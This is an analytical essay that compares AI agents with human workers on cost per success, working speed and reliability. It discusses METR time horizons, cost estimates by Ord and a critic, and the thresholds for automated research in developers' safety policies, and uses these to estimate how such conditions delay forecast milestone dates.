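Cost per success is all the money spent on a task, including failed attempts and checking, divided by the number of successes. The price of running the model is the easiest part to find, but it depends on who is paying. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, published a monthly OpenAI bill of $1.3 million for 100 agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts this at about $13,000 an agent. An engineer at $120 an hour would cost about $20,000 for a 167-hour month. But the bill doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed, so nobody can calculate their cost per success from it.

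Flat-rate subscriptions hide part of the cost of AI agents. Companies designed these plans for people typing questions into a chat, and an agent that runs all day uses far more computing. The Next Web describes the difference as a subsidy that either the provider absorbs or the user pays. For this reason, Anthropic stopped its subscribers from running OpenClaw on flat-rate plans. Comparing a $200 subscription with a worker's salary therefore understates the cost of using an agent.

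The cost of using AI should include the human time it requires. People stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI analyzed. At $120 an hour, an intervention that takes an engineer half an hour adds $60 to the cost of the task. Companies also pay to connect agents to their systems and to repair damage from errors that checks miss.

Whether an AI is cheaper than a human worker depends partly on whose wage the definition uses. The experts in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark earned about $54 an hour, while METR used $150 an hour for skilled programmers. An AI that costs $60 to do an hour of human work is cheaper than the programmers but more expensive than the experts. Benefits make up about 30% of what American employers pay for labor, so an employee with a wage of $100 an hour costs about $143 an hour. The human cost also includes failed attempts and the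 time others spend reviewing the work, as the AI's cost does.

### What an hour of AI work costs

In December 2025, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined how much it costs to have AI agents do the work a person does in an hour. Ord, who wrote it, asked METR what its tests had cost. METR explained that it runs each model until its results stop improving, and sometimes spends many times more than necessary to be sure they have, so its total spending is a poor guide to what the work needs to cost. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's 50% horizon lengthens as its budget per task rises.

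The line for humans on this chart is almost straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Ord puts their best rate at $120 an hour. The models' curves rise quickly at first and then flatten, so each model has a budget at which an hour's worth of human work costs least. At that budget, that hour of work cost $0.40 with Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $40 with o3.

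Models cost much more per hour on tasks near the limit of their ability. Grok 4's price rose to $13 an hour where its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is what an engineer costs. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, almost three times the engineer's rate.

These prices are per attempt, and a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. One attempt by o3 at a 90-minute task cost 1.5 × $350, or $525, so a success cost $1,050 on average, compared with the $180 an engineer would have charged.

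Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, though the correlation was weak. If this pattern holds, METR's trend partly reflects higher spending, and models will be impractically expensive when they first reach a given horizon. Ord likened this to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. He cautioned that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of the older o1, so the true costs might be several times lower.

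### The reply to Ord

In 2026, a critic of Ord used METR's public data to estimate the cost of individual test runs, multiplying the tokens in each run by the model's list price. The critic then divided this by the cost of a person doing the same task. On tasks close to a model's 50% horizon, successful runs by the best models typically cost about 3% as much as a person. This ratio hadn't risen as horizons lengthened, and runs cost more only because the models were doing longer tasks.

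The critic then recalculated the 50% horizons, counting a run only if it succeeded and cost less than a set fraction of the human price. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human price, horizons still doubled about every three months, as they did without a cap. A cap shortens every model's horizon, so a milestone with a cost condition is reached later than one without. But if both horizons double at the same pace, the delay stays the same as tasks get longer.

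The main disagreement is about what GPT-5's two-hour tasks cost. The critic found that the model's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's hourly rate implies $240 for an attempt at a two-hour task. The estimates differ because Ord divided the budget per task by the horizon the model reached with it. A larger budget lengthens the horizon mainly by letting the model finish much longer tasks, some of them four hours or more, which raises the whole curve. Ord's cost for a two-hour task is therefore based on a budget that the model needs only for the most expensive long tasks. The critic estimated that this overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

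The table uses both estimates to calculate GPT-5's cost per success. The calculation assumes that the model succeeds half the time, that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and that an engineer spends half an hour checking each attempt.

| GPT-5 on a task of about two hours | Ord's estimate | The critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for one attempt | $240 | $1.29 |
| Computing for two attempts | $480 | $2.58 |
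| Checking two attempts | $120 | $120 |
| Total cost per success | $600 | $123 |
| An engineer doing the task alone | $240 | $240 |

By the critic's figures, computing makes up about 2% of the total cost. GPT-5 would cost about half as much as the engineer, not 3% as much, and cheaper tokens would make almost no difference.

Neither estimate quite measures cost per success. Ord's is a spending limit that most runs never reach. The critic's is a median, which doesn't reflect rare but very expensive runs. If nine runs cost $1 each and the tenth costs $100, the median is $1 and the average is $10.90. The critic also left failed runs out of the main analysis. Including them raised costs for o1 and o3, which often spent heavily before failing, but made little difference for most other models. Models may also succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make all the ratios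 too low.

METR could settle the question by running every model with the same agent software at several spending limits and publishing the dollar cost of every run, including the failures. Dividing total spending by the number of successes at each task length would give the cost per success. Ord would be right if this cost rose relative to wages from one generation of models to the next.

The critic's evidence on the trend is better than Ord's because it covers more models and uses the actual length of their runs. Ord's claim that hourly costs were rising relied heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose prices are doubtful. But the critic's 3% shouldn't be taken as the price of a finished piece of work.

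### Cheaper up to a certain budget

Much AI research is judged by how much it improves something, rather than by whether it succeeds or fails. For example, spending more on making a program faster usually makes it a little faster still. For such work, METR proposes an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets but less on larger ones.

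METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Two leading contributors estimated that making the training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then ran agents on the record program from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to train the model.

After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. An agent with a $3,000 horizon achieved about the same speedup as $3,000 of human labor, or 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of the best models' changes.

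An agent that beats a person when each has a budget of $1,000 may still lose when each has $10,000, even if a company spends the larger budget on running the agent ten times. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only some of the branches. The agent quickly finds the improvements within its reach, and further runs mostly find the same ones.

A company therefore shouldn't spend the whole expenditure horizon on the agent. Suppose an agent's first $1,000 makes training 1% faster, which would cost $2,500 in human labor, and its next $2,000 adds only another 0.2%, which would cost $500. The expenditure horizon is $3,000, because at that point the agent has cost as much as a person would have for the same 1.2% speedup. But the company saves the most, $1,500, if it stops the agent after $1,000 and hires a person for the remaining 0.2%.

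Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would have lengthened the horizons much, because the agents had run out of improvements to find. The human cost of $2,500 includes only labor, so the comparison somewhat favors the humans.

The method stops working if agents become better value than people at every budget, because the two curves would then never cross. METR points out that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research, including those in many developers' safety policies.

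### Long tasks and the cost of failure

Some people expect cost to become a bigger obstacle as tasks get longer. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, but the AI's cost per success also includes its failed attempts, and it fails more often on long tasks. In Ord's half-life model, with its constant failure rate, the cost of failures grows exponentially. Let *c* be the AI's cost for each hour of human work in a task, *w* the person's wage, *h* the AI's 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task, all in hours or dollars per hour. If checking is free, the costs per success are:

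AI: *c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

Person: *w* × *t*

The two costs are equal when *t* = *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*). At the critic's figure of 3%, *t* is about five times the 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours would then be cheaper than a person on tasks of up to ten hours, but on a 20-hour task each success by the AI would cost 31 times as much as one by the person. Cutting the AI's price 13-fold would raise the limit from ten hours to about 17.5, while doubling the 50% horizon would raise it to 20.

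This exponential growth depends on the half-life model. METR's curve falls more gradually on long tasks. With GPT-5's slope, the same AI would succeed on 13% of 20-hour tasks, and each success would cost 22% of what a person would cost, instead of 31 times as much. If checking each attempt cost a tenth as much as paying a person to do the task, checking would cost more than running the AI, and the total cost per success would rise to 97% of the person's.

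Dividing the job also weakens the argument. Suppose the AI does the 20 hours of work as ten two-hour pieces, and someone checks each piece before the next one begins. If the AI's failures are random, it needs two attempts per piece on average. Computing then costs 6% as much as the person. If each check costs a tenth as much as having the person do the piece, the total rises to 26%. Failures also cost less when agents notice early that they are stuck. The argument is strongest for jobs that cannot be divided or checked before the end.

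People's costs don't rise in exact proportion to length either, because people also fail more often on long tasks, as METR's contractors did.

One effect does support the argument. Most agent software sends the model the full record of its work at every step, so the total text the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Developers limit the cost by charging less for repeated text and by having agents summarize their records.

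### Falling prices and rising bills

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell between nine-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Both estimates measure the price of answering test questions, not the price of finished work.

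Spending has still risen. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. According to The Rundown AI, the median was $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the same growth, a fourfold rise in about two months. Udinmwen reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

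These amounts are now similar to the cost of the researchers. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, half the cost of the median researcher's daily agent use. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, more than the median researcher's agent use but much less than the heaviest users spend. OpenAI presumably pays less for agent use than its customers do, although it can't sell the computing that its staff use.

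The median respondent to OpenAI's survey would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its agents. If a team of ten did this, it would save the cost of four researchers, and the remaining six would use $14,400 of agents a day. The trade would save money if a researcher costs more than $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year. By this rough calculation, OpenAI's agents were worth about what they cost, but not many times more.

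That is hard to reconcile with the critic's 3%. If an AI could do an hour of human work for 3% of $120, or $3.60, then $2,400 would buy each researcher 667 hours of work a day. Nobody at OpenAI has claimed anything like that. The gap probably arises because researchers run several agents at once, discard much of what they produce, use the most expensive models and assign messier work than METR's test tasks. The cost per success in real use may therefore be many times higher than in METR's data, even if the critic is right about the trend.

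Spending on AI can rise without AI becoming more expensive relative to people, because a researcher who spends four times as much may be getting four times as many successful results. OpenAI could show whether this is happening by publishing the number of successful tasks alongside the spending.

Company budgets are even less useful to forecasters estimating the price of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but this spending includes training new models as well as serving customers.

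### Why old abilities get cheap while new ones stay expensive

The price of a given level of performance can fall 13-fold a year while companies' bills rise, because companies keep buying the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or increased even as the price of the same performance fell, partly because the models had become larger.

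AI can therefore gain an ability well before that ability is affordable to use. If an AI first does some kind of work at ten times the price of a person, and the price falls 13-fold a year, it matches the person's price after about 11 months. At that rate, o3's price of $3,000 a puzzle would take two and a half years to fall to a person's $5. By then, the best models would be doing harder things, possibly at ten times the price of a person again. So AI could always be cheaper than people at everything it could do a few years earlier, and more expensive at what it had just learned.

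Requiring AI to be cheaper than a human worker has little effect on a milestone that concerns one well-defined ability, because the price falls soon after the ability arrives. The requirement matters more for a definition that covers every task, such as Grace and colleagues', because AI reaches that milestone only when the last task it learns to do better than people also becomes cheap.

The 13-fold decline applies to the cost of running models, so prices for some work may also fall much more slowly. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up most of the cost. If they account for 80% of a project's cost and models become 13 times cheaper, the project becomes only about 18% cheaper. Savings are also limited when most of the cost is an expert's time for checking, and that time gets more expensive as wages rise.

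## As fast as a human, or many times faster

Having an expert check an AI's work takes time as well as money. Some milestone definitions therefore require the AI to be both fast and cheap, but "fast" can mean very different things.

Suppose a bank wants a new feature in its payment software. A skilled engineer would need 12 hours to write it, and an AI agent needs two. Either way, the bank's security team then takes nine working days to approve it. The task's length, which is what a time horizon measures, is 12 hours. The agent works six times as fast as the engineer, but customers get the feature after about 9¼ working days instead of 10½, only 12% sooner. An AI company could truthfully advertise that its agent does 12-hour tasks or that it works six times as fast as an engineer, but the bank couldn't work out from either claim when the feature will be ready.

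### How fast agents work

AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR says this is mainly because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages, and they have to look up less. Many also write code faster. METR doesn't publish an exact figure because the time agents take varies greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it.

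METR compares agents with skilled newcomers to a project. In repairs to METR's own software, maintainers were five to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. An agent six times as fast as a contractor would therefore be slightly faster than the maintainer on some repairs and take three times as long on others.

The comparison also leaves out failed attempts and checking. If an agent spends 20 minutes on a task that takes a person two hours, succeeds half the time, and needs someone to spend 15 minutes checking each attempt, a success takes 70 minutes on average. The agent is then 1.7 times as fast as a person, compared with six times if only the 20 minutes are counted.

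A time horizon includes a loose speed condition, because METR ends a run that reaches a limit on time or tokens. But the horizon does not show how much an agent speeds up research. METR explains in its note on limits that working this out would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and writing code by hand while they use the agent, for example from screen recordings.

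### Definitions with a speed clause

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes "powerful AI" that would run as millions of copies, each able to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as a system whose copies finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer at the company running it.

Other definitions measure how fast a whole company makes progress. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous AI abilities, sets a "critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. A company could reach it by making a generation's worth of progress in its models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

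| Definition | What has to be fast | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | each copy's reading and acting | 10 to 100 times a person |
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | each copy's completed coding tasks | 30 times the company's best engineer |
| Critical self-improvement (OpenAI, 2025) | progress between model generations | 5 times the 2024 pace |
| Automated research (Anthropic) | overall progress in AI abilities | 2 times the pace without much help from AI |

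Larger speedups are not necessarily harder to reach. Amodei expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That is a speedup of only about ten times, because experiments on cells and patients take time however fast the AI thinks.

### What the superhuman coder demands

The full definition of the superhuman coder also requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working at 30 times the speed of the best engineer. Together, the copies would do at least 900 times as much coding as the human engineers.

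A hypothetical company with 1,000 research engineers and a computing budget of $10 billion a quarter, about what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026, would have $500 million a quarter for 30,000 copies, or about $16,700 each. A copy running day and night would cost $7.60 an hour and would have to do 30 hours of the best engineer's work in that time. Each hour of engineering work could therefore cost at most about 25 cents. The lowest estimate of what current models cost on METR's tasks is 3% of an engineer's $120 an hour, or $3.60, which is 14 times as much.

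With the same budget and only 100 engineers, the company could spend about $2.50 on each hour's worth of engineering. The same model could therefore be a superhuman coder at a company with a lot of computing per engineer, but not at one with less.

The speed requirement is also demanding, since the AI has to finish in four minutes a task that takes the best engineer two hours. If the agent writes 60,000 tokens, including its reasoning, it needs 20 minutes at 50 tokens a second, which is six times as fast as the engineer. To finish in four minutes, it would have to write 250 tokens a second without pausing. If it also has to run tests that take two minutes, it would need 500 tokens a second, and if the tests take more than four minutes, no writing speed would be enough. With shorter tests, it could also meet the requirement by writing fewer tokens, since the definition is based on the time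 taken to finish the task, not writing speed.

### Why speed costs money

A chip has to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, from memory to produce each new token. One reading can serve many requests at once, so AI companies process requests in large batches. A larger batch makes each token cheaper but each request slower.

For example, a server might generate 50 tokens a second for each of 100 requests, or 250 tokens a second for each of 10. The second setting is five times as fast for the user, but the server's total output falls from 5,000 tokens a second to 2,500, so each token costs twice as much. A company trying to build a superhuman coder would have to meet the price of 25 cents an hour at the more expensive setting.

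Smaller models are usually faster and cheaper, but they are less capable. Developers can also make an agent more reliable by having it reason for longer, which slows it down, or by running several copies at once and taking a vote, which costs more but takes little extra time. A definition with conditions on reliability, cost and speed therefore has to require that one system meet all of them at the same settings. Otherwise, a company could meet each condition separately by changing the settings.

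### Why more copies don't replace faster ones

A company could also do 900 times as much coding with 900 times as many copies working at human speed. This would be just as useful for work that is easy to split up, such as searching ten million words of text for one sentence. But METR describes a typical long task as more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

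If a job has 20 steps that each take a person one eight-hour working day, and each step depends on the one before, a thousand copies of an AI system working at human speed still need 20 working days, while a single copy working 30 times as fast needs five hours and 20 minutes.

This difference affects how people interpret claims about AI speeding up researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a tenfold speedup to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing it as giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done as one. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much.

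Extra copies of an AI system can save time when nobody knows which approach will work. If a researcher has ten ideas for fixing a bug, ten copies can try them all at once, so the researcher doesn't have to wait for one to fail before trying the next.

### Waiting for experiments and people

Even very fast agents have to wait for things they can't speed up. If AI speeds up a share *f* of a project *s* times and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

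1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If AI makes 80% of a project 30 times as fast, the whole project runs 1/(0.2 + 0.8/30) = 4.4 times as fast.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | AI is 5 times as fast | AI is 30 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
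|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 12.2 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 23.3 | 100 |

When AI does half of a project, raising its speed from five to 30 times human speed shortens the project only a little. To make the whole project ten times as fast, an AI working at the higher speed would have to do 93% of the work.

In AI research, a faster agent doesn't shorten training runs, which may take weeks, or the time researchers spend deciding what to try next. Waiting for people can also remove most of an agent's speed advantage. An agent working at 30 times human speed finishes an eight-hour task in 16 minutes. If it has to wait an hour for the answer to one question, the task takes 76 minutes, and the agent is only 6.3 times as fast as a human.

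The formula assumes that people keep working the same way, which is probably too pessimistic. If coding takes almost no time, researchers can write more careful code for each experiment, or choose projects that need a lot of code and few experiments. In Cotra's model, labor and computing for experiments are equally important and can partly replace each other, and progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Multiplying labor by 30 makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and multiplying it by 900 makes it 30 times as fast. This speedup has no upper limit, whereas in the first model, speeding up 80% of the work could never make the project more than five times as fast.

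Neither model is likely to be right at the extremes. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips can plan each experiment more carefully, but they eventually need the result. Deciding between the models would take evidence about where research projects get stuck.

### Testing a threshold on pace

Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for its automated research threshold, either of which is enough. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate. Anthropic reworded the second condition in April 2026 after readers found it unclear.

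Anthropic defines double the rate as making two years' worth of progress in one year. If the computing used for training normally triples in a year, and better methods make it three times as effective, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

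Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. If training computing still only triples in a year, better methods have to supply a 27-fold gain instead of a threefold one, which is three years' worth of improvement in one year. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she rounds to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Her model also requires computing for experiments, so labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She thinks the labor speedup needed now might be about tenfold, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's fivefold threshold would require methods to improve nine times as fast as before and labor to speed up about 81 times.

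Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. These figures are compatible with a doubling of overall progress but are weak evidence for it, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and more code doesn't always mean more progress.

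To get more direct evidence, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR's best estimate was that abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

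METR's 1.9-fold figure for benchmark tasks comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

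METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. That is less than double, but Anthropic's threshold doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic made them because the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing evidence. Whether bottlenecks exist matters for choosing between Amdahl's law and Cotra's model. METR found none holding back Anthropic's progress, but the analysis behind that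 finding is secret.

### Pace is visible only afterwards

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speedup for July below the threshold of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. With an uncertainty of 30% or more in either direction, that figure can't be distinguished from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

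On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

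Including expectations makes the threshold more useful as a warning. A faster pace shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind the new models is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would act too late. But if Anthropic relies on a forecast to decide that it has met the threshold, nobody outside the company can verify that decision. The filing doesn't name the future models or say how large a speedup Anthropic expects from them.

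A pace condition removes the need for separate thresholds for the AI's reliability, price and working speed, because all three affect the pace. But pace also depends on factors other than the AI. Two companies with identical models would progress at different speeds if one had ten times as many chips, and only one of them might meet the definition. Forecasters should therefore use pace only to forecast the speed of progress, and measure the AI's work directly if they want to know what AI can do.

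### Whether a slow system should count

An AI might do excellent work but take ten days to fix a bug that a programmer fixes in one. Ten copies would fix as many bugs a month as the programmer does, so a company with a long list of minor bugs could use them if the price were low enough. But a company whose website is down can't wait ten days, and more copies wouldn't speed up the fix.

For some work, speed hardly matters. Claude took 11 days to write its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof would still have been a great achievement if it had taken a year. A safety threshold that required an AI to be as fast as an expert could also miss dangers, because an attacker could still get a working weapon from an AI that took a month to design it.

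For other tasks, a late result is a failure. A driverless car that recognizes a pedestrian five seconds too late has not driven safely. The simplest solution is to include the deadline in the task, so that late answers lower the success rate. A definition then doesn't need a general requirement to match human speed, which would be too lenient for driving and needlessly strict for mathematics.

The speed requirement is harder to decide for a milestone about automating research. Slow copies of an AI as good as the best researchers could explore thousands of ideas at once, which might be enough to speed up a field with plenty of untested ideas and enough chips to test them. They would do little to speed up a field where each discovery depends on the last. The superhuman coder's 30-fold clause avoids this uncertainty by requiring both many copies and high speed. A model that did all of a company's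 coding perfectly at five times human speed would therefore not qualify, even though the company would no longer need its engineers to write code.

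## How the conditions move forecast dates

An AI that codes perfectly at five times human speed fails a definition that requires 30 times. The higher speed requirement delays the milestone by months if AI is getting faster quickly, or by years if progress is slow. Reliability and cost conditions work the same way. Forecasters can use METR's time horizons to calculate the delay from a reliability condition.

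### A rule for the delay

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Before a model can do 137-minute tasks at 80% reliability, the 80% horizon has to grow 5.5-fold. Two doublings would make it four times as long and three would make it eight times as long, so this takes log₂ 5.5, or about 2.5, doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026, the stricter milestone arrives about nine months after the looser one. In general,

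delay = doubling time × log₂(looser horizon / stricter horizon)

The target length doesn't appear in the formula, so an 80% reliability requirement delays a one-day milestone and a one-year milestone by the same amount. The table applies the formula to GPT-5's curves. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

| Required success rate | 50% horizon is longer by | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
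|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5 times | 9 months | 17 months |
| 90%, METR's curve | 15 times | 14 months | 27 months |
| 99%, constant failure rate | 69 times | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99%, METR's curve | 281 times | 29 months | 57 months |
| 99%, Weibull curve | 574 times | 33 months | 64 months |

The delays stay short because they grow with the logarithm of the ratio between the horizons. If GPT-5's 50% horizon had been 11 times its 80% horizon instead of 5.5 times, the delay would be only one doubling time longer. The doubling time seems fairly reliable for past models. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times changed it by less than 10%, which would change the 80% delay by less than a month.

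Public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. A one-month horizon at 50% would arrive about nine and a half months after METR's publication date, in early September 2027. At 80% it would arrive in late May 2028 using GPT-5's ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, or in late October 2028 using the larger ratio in METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6. At 99% it would arrive between mid-2029 and mid-2030, depending on the curve. If growth slowed to one doubling every seven months, the 50% date would move to June 2028 and the 80% date to November 2029.

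### Does the gap between the horizons stay the same?

The rule assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same speed, but in METR's published figures for 2025 and early 2026, the 50% horizon doubled faster. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the 50% horizon grew from 59 to 870 minutes, doubling about every 3.1 months. The 80% horizon grew from 15 to 63 minutes, doubling every 5.8 months.

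A forecaster in February 2025 who knew the 3.1-month doubling time in advance would have predicted from the rule an 80% horizon of about an hour by the end of August 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell well short of that, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026. The delay was 12 months instead of six.

If the two horizons double at different speeds, the delay has a second part:

delay = *d*₈₀ × log₂(ratio) + (*d*₈₀ − *d*₅₀) × log₂(target length / 50% horizon now)

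Here *d*₅₀ and *d*₈₀ are the two doubling times. The second part grows with the length of the target, so a strict condition delays a distant milestone more than a near one. With doubling times of 3.6 and 5.8 months and GPT-5's ratio, the delay for a one-month horizon is 20 months instead of nine, and the 80% date moves from May 2028 to May 2029.

Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed the change in early 2026 and disagreed about its cause. One pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, with no sudden jump. Another relayed a suggestion that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons. METR's March reanalysis supports the noise explanation, since a small change to the data cut the model's ratio of 50% to 80% horizon from nearly 14 to under 4.5. OpenAI's internal data are evidence against it, because the 80% horizon there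 barely moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The fixed ratio is a reasonable default for tasks like METR's, but forecasts that apply it to real work are probably optimistic.

The rule also treats every doubling as equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. For a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon, GPT-5's slope gives a 99% horizon of about six minutes, which is within that range. Its 99% horizon could then grow to 30 minutes much faster than the rule predicts, which might shorten the 99% delay by up to eight months. The same models' 80% horizons are already hours long, so this effect no longer speeds their growth.

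### How AI 2027 added its delays

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the dates behind AI 2027. It used two methods to forecast when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder.

The first approach extended METR's time-horizon trend. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed a doubling time of about 4.5 months. The forecasters took the date when the horizon would be long enough, added about four months for cost and speed, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. The cost and speed delay was short because METR's agents already worked about five times as fast as people and cost perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much on average.

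Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic gave very different estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. At 80% reliability, Lifland's median was ten years of human work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best engineers, but he set a longer horizon because METR's tasks are tidier and METR timed newcomers. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, the gap between the two medians moves the forecast date by more than two years. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays it by about ten months.

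The second method started from the date when an AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that METR also uses. The forecasters then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. They defined the gaps so that each step was strictly harder than the last, which let them add the times. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates. The figures are median months of progress at the 2024 pace.

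| Gap to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability, at human cost and speed | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specific projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times as many copies, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
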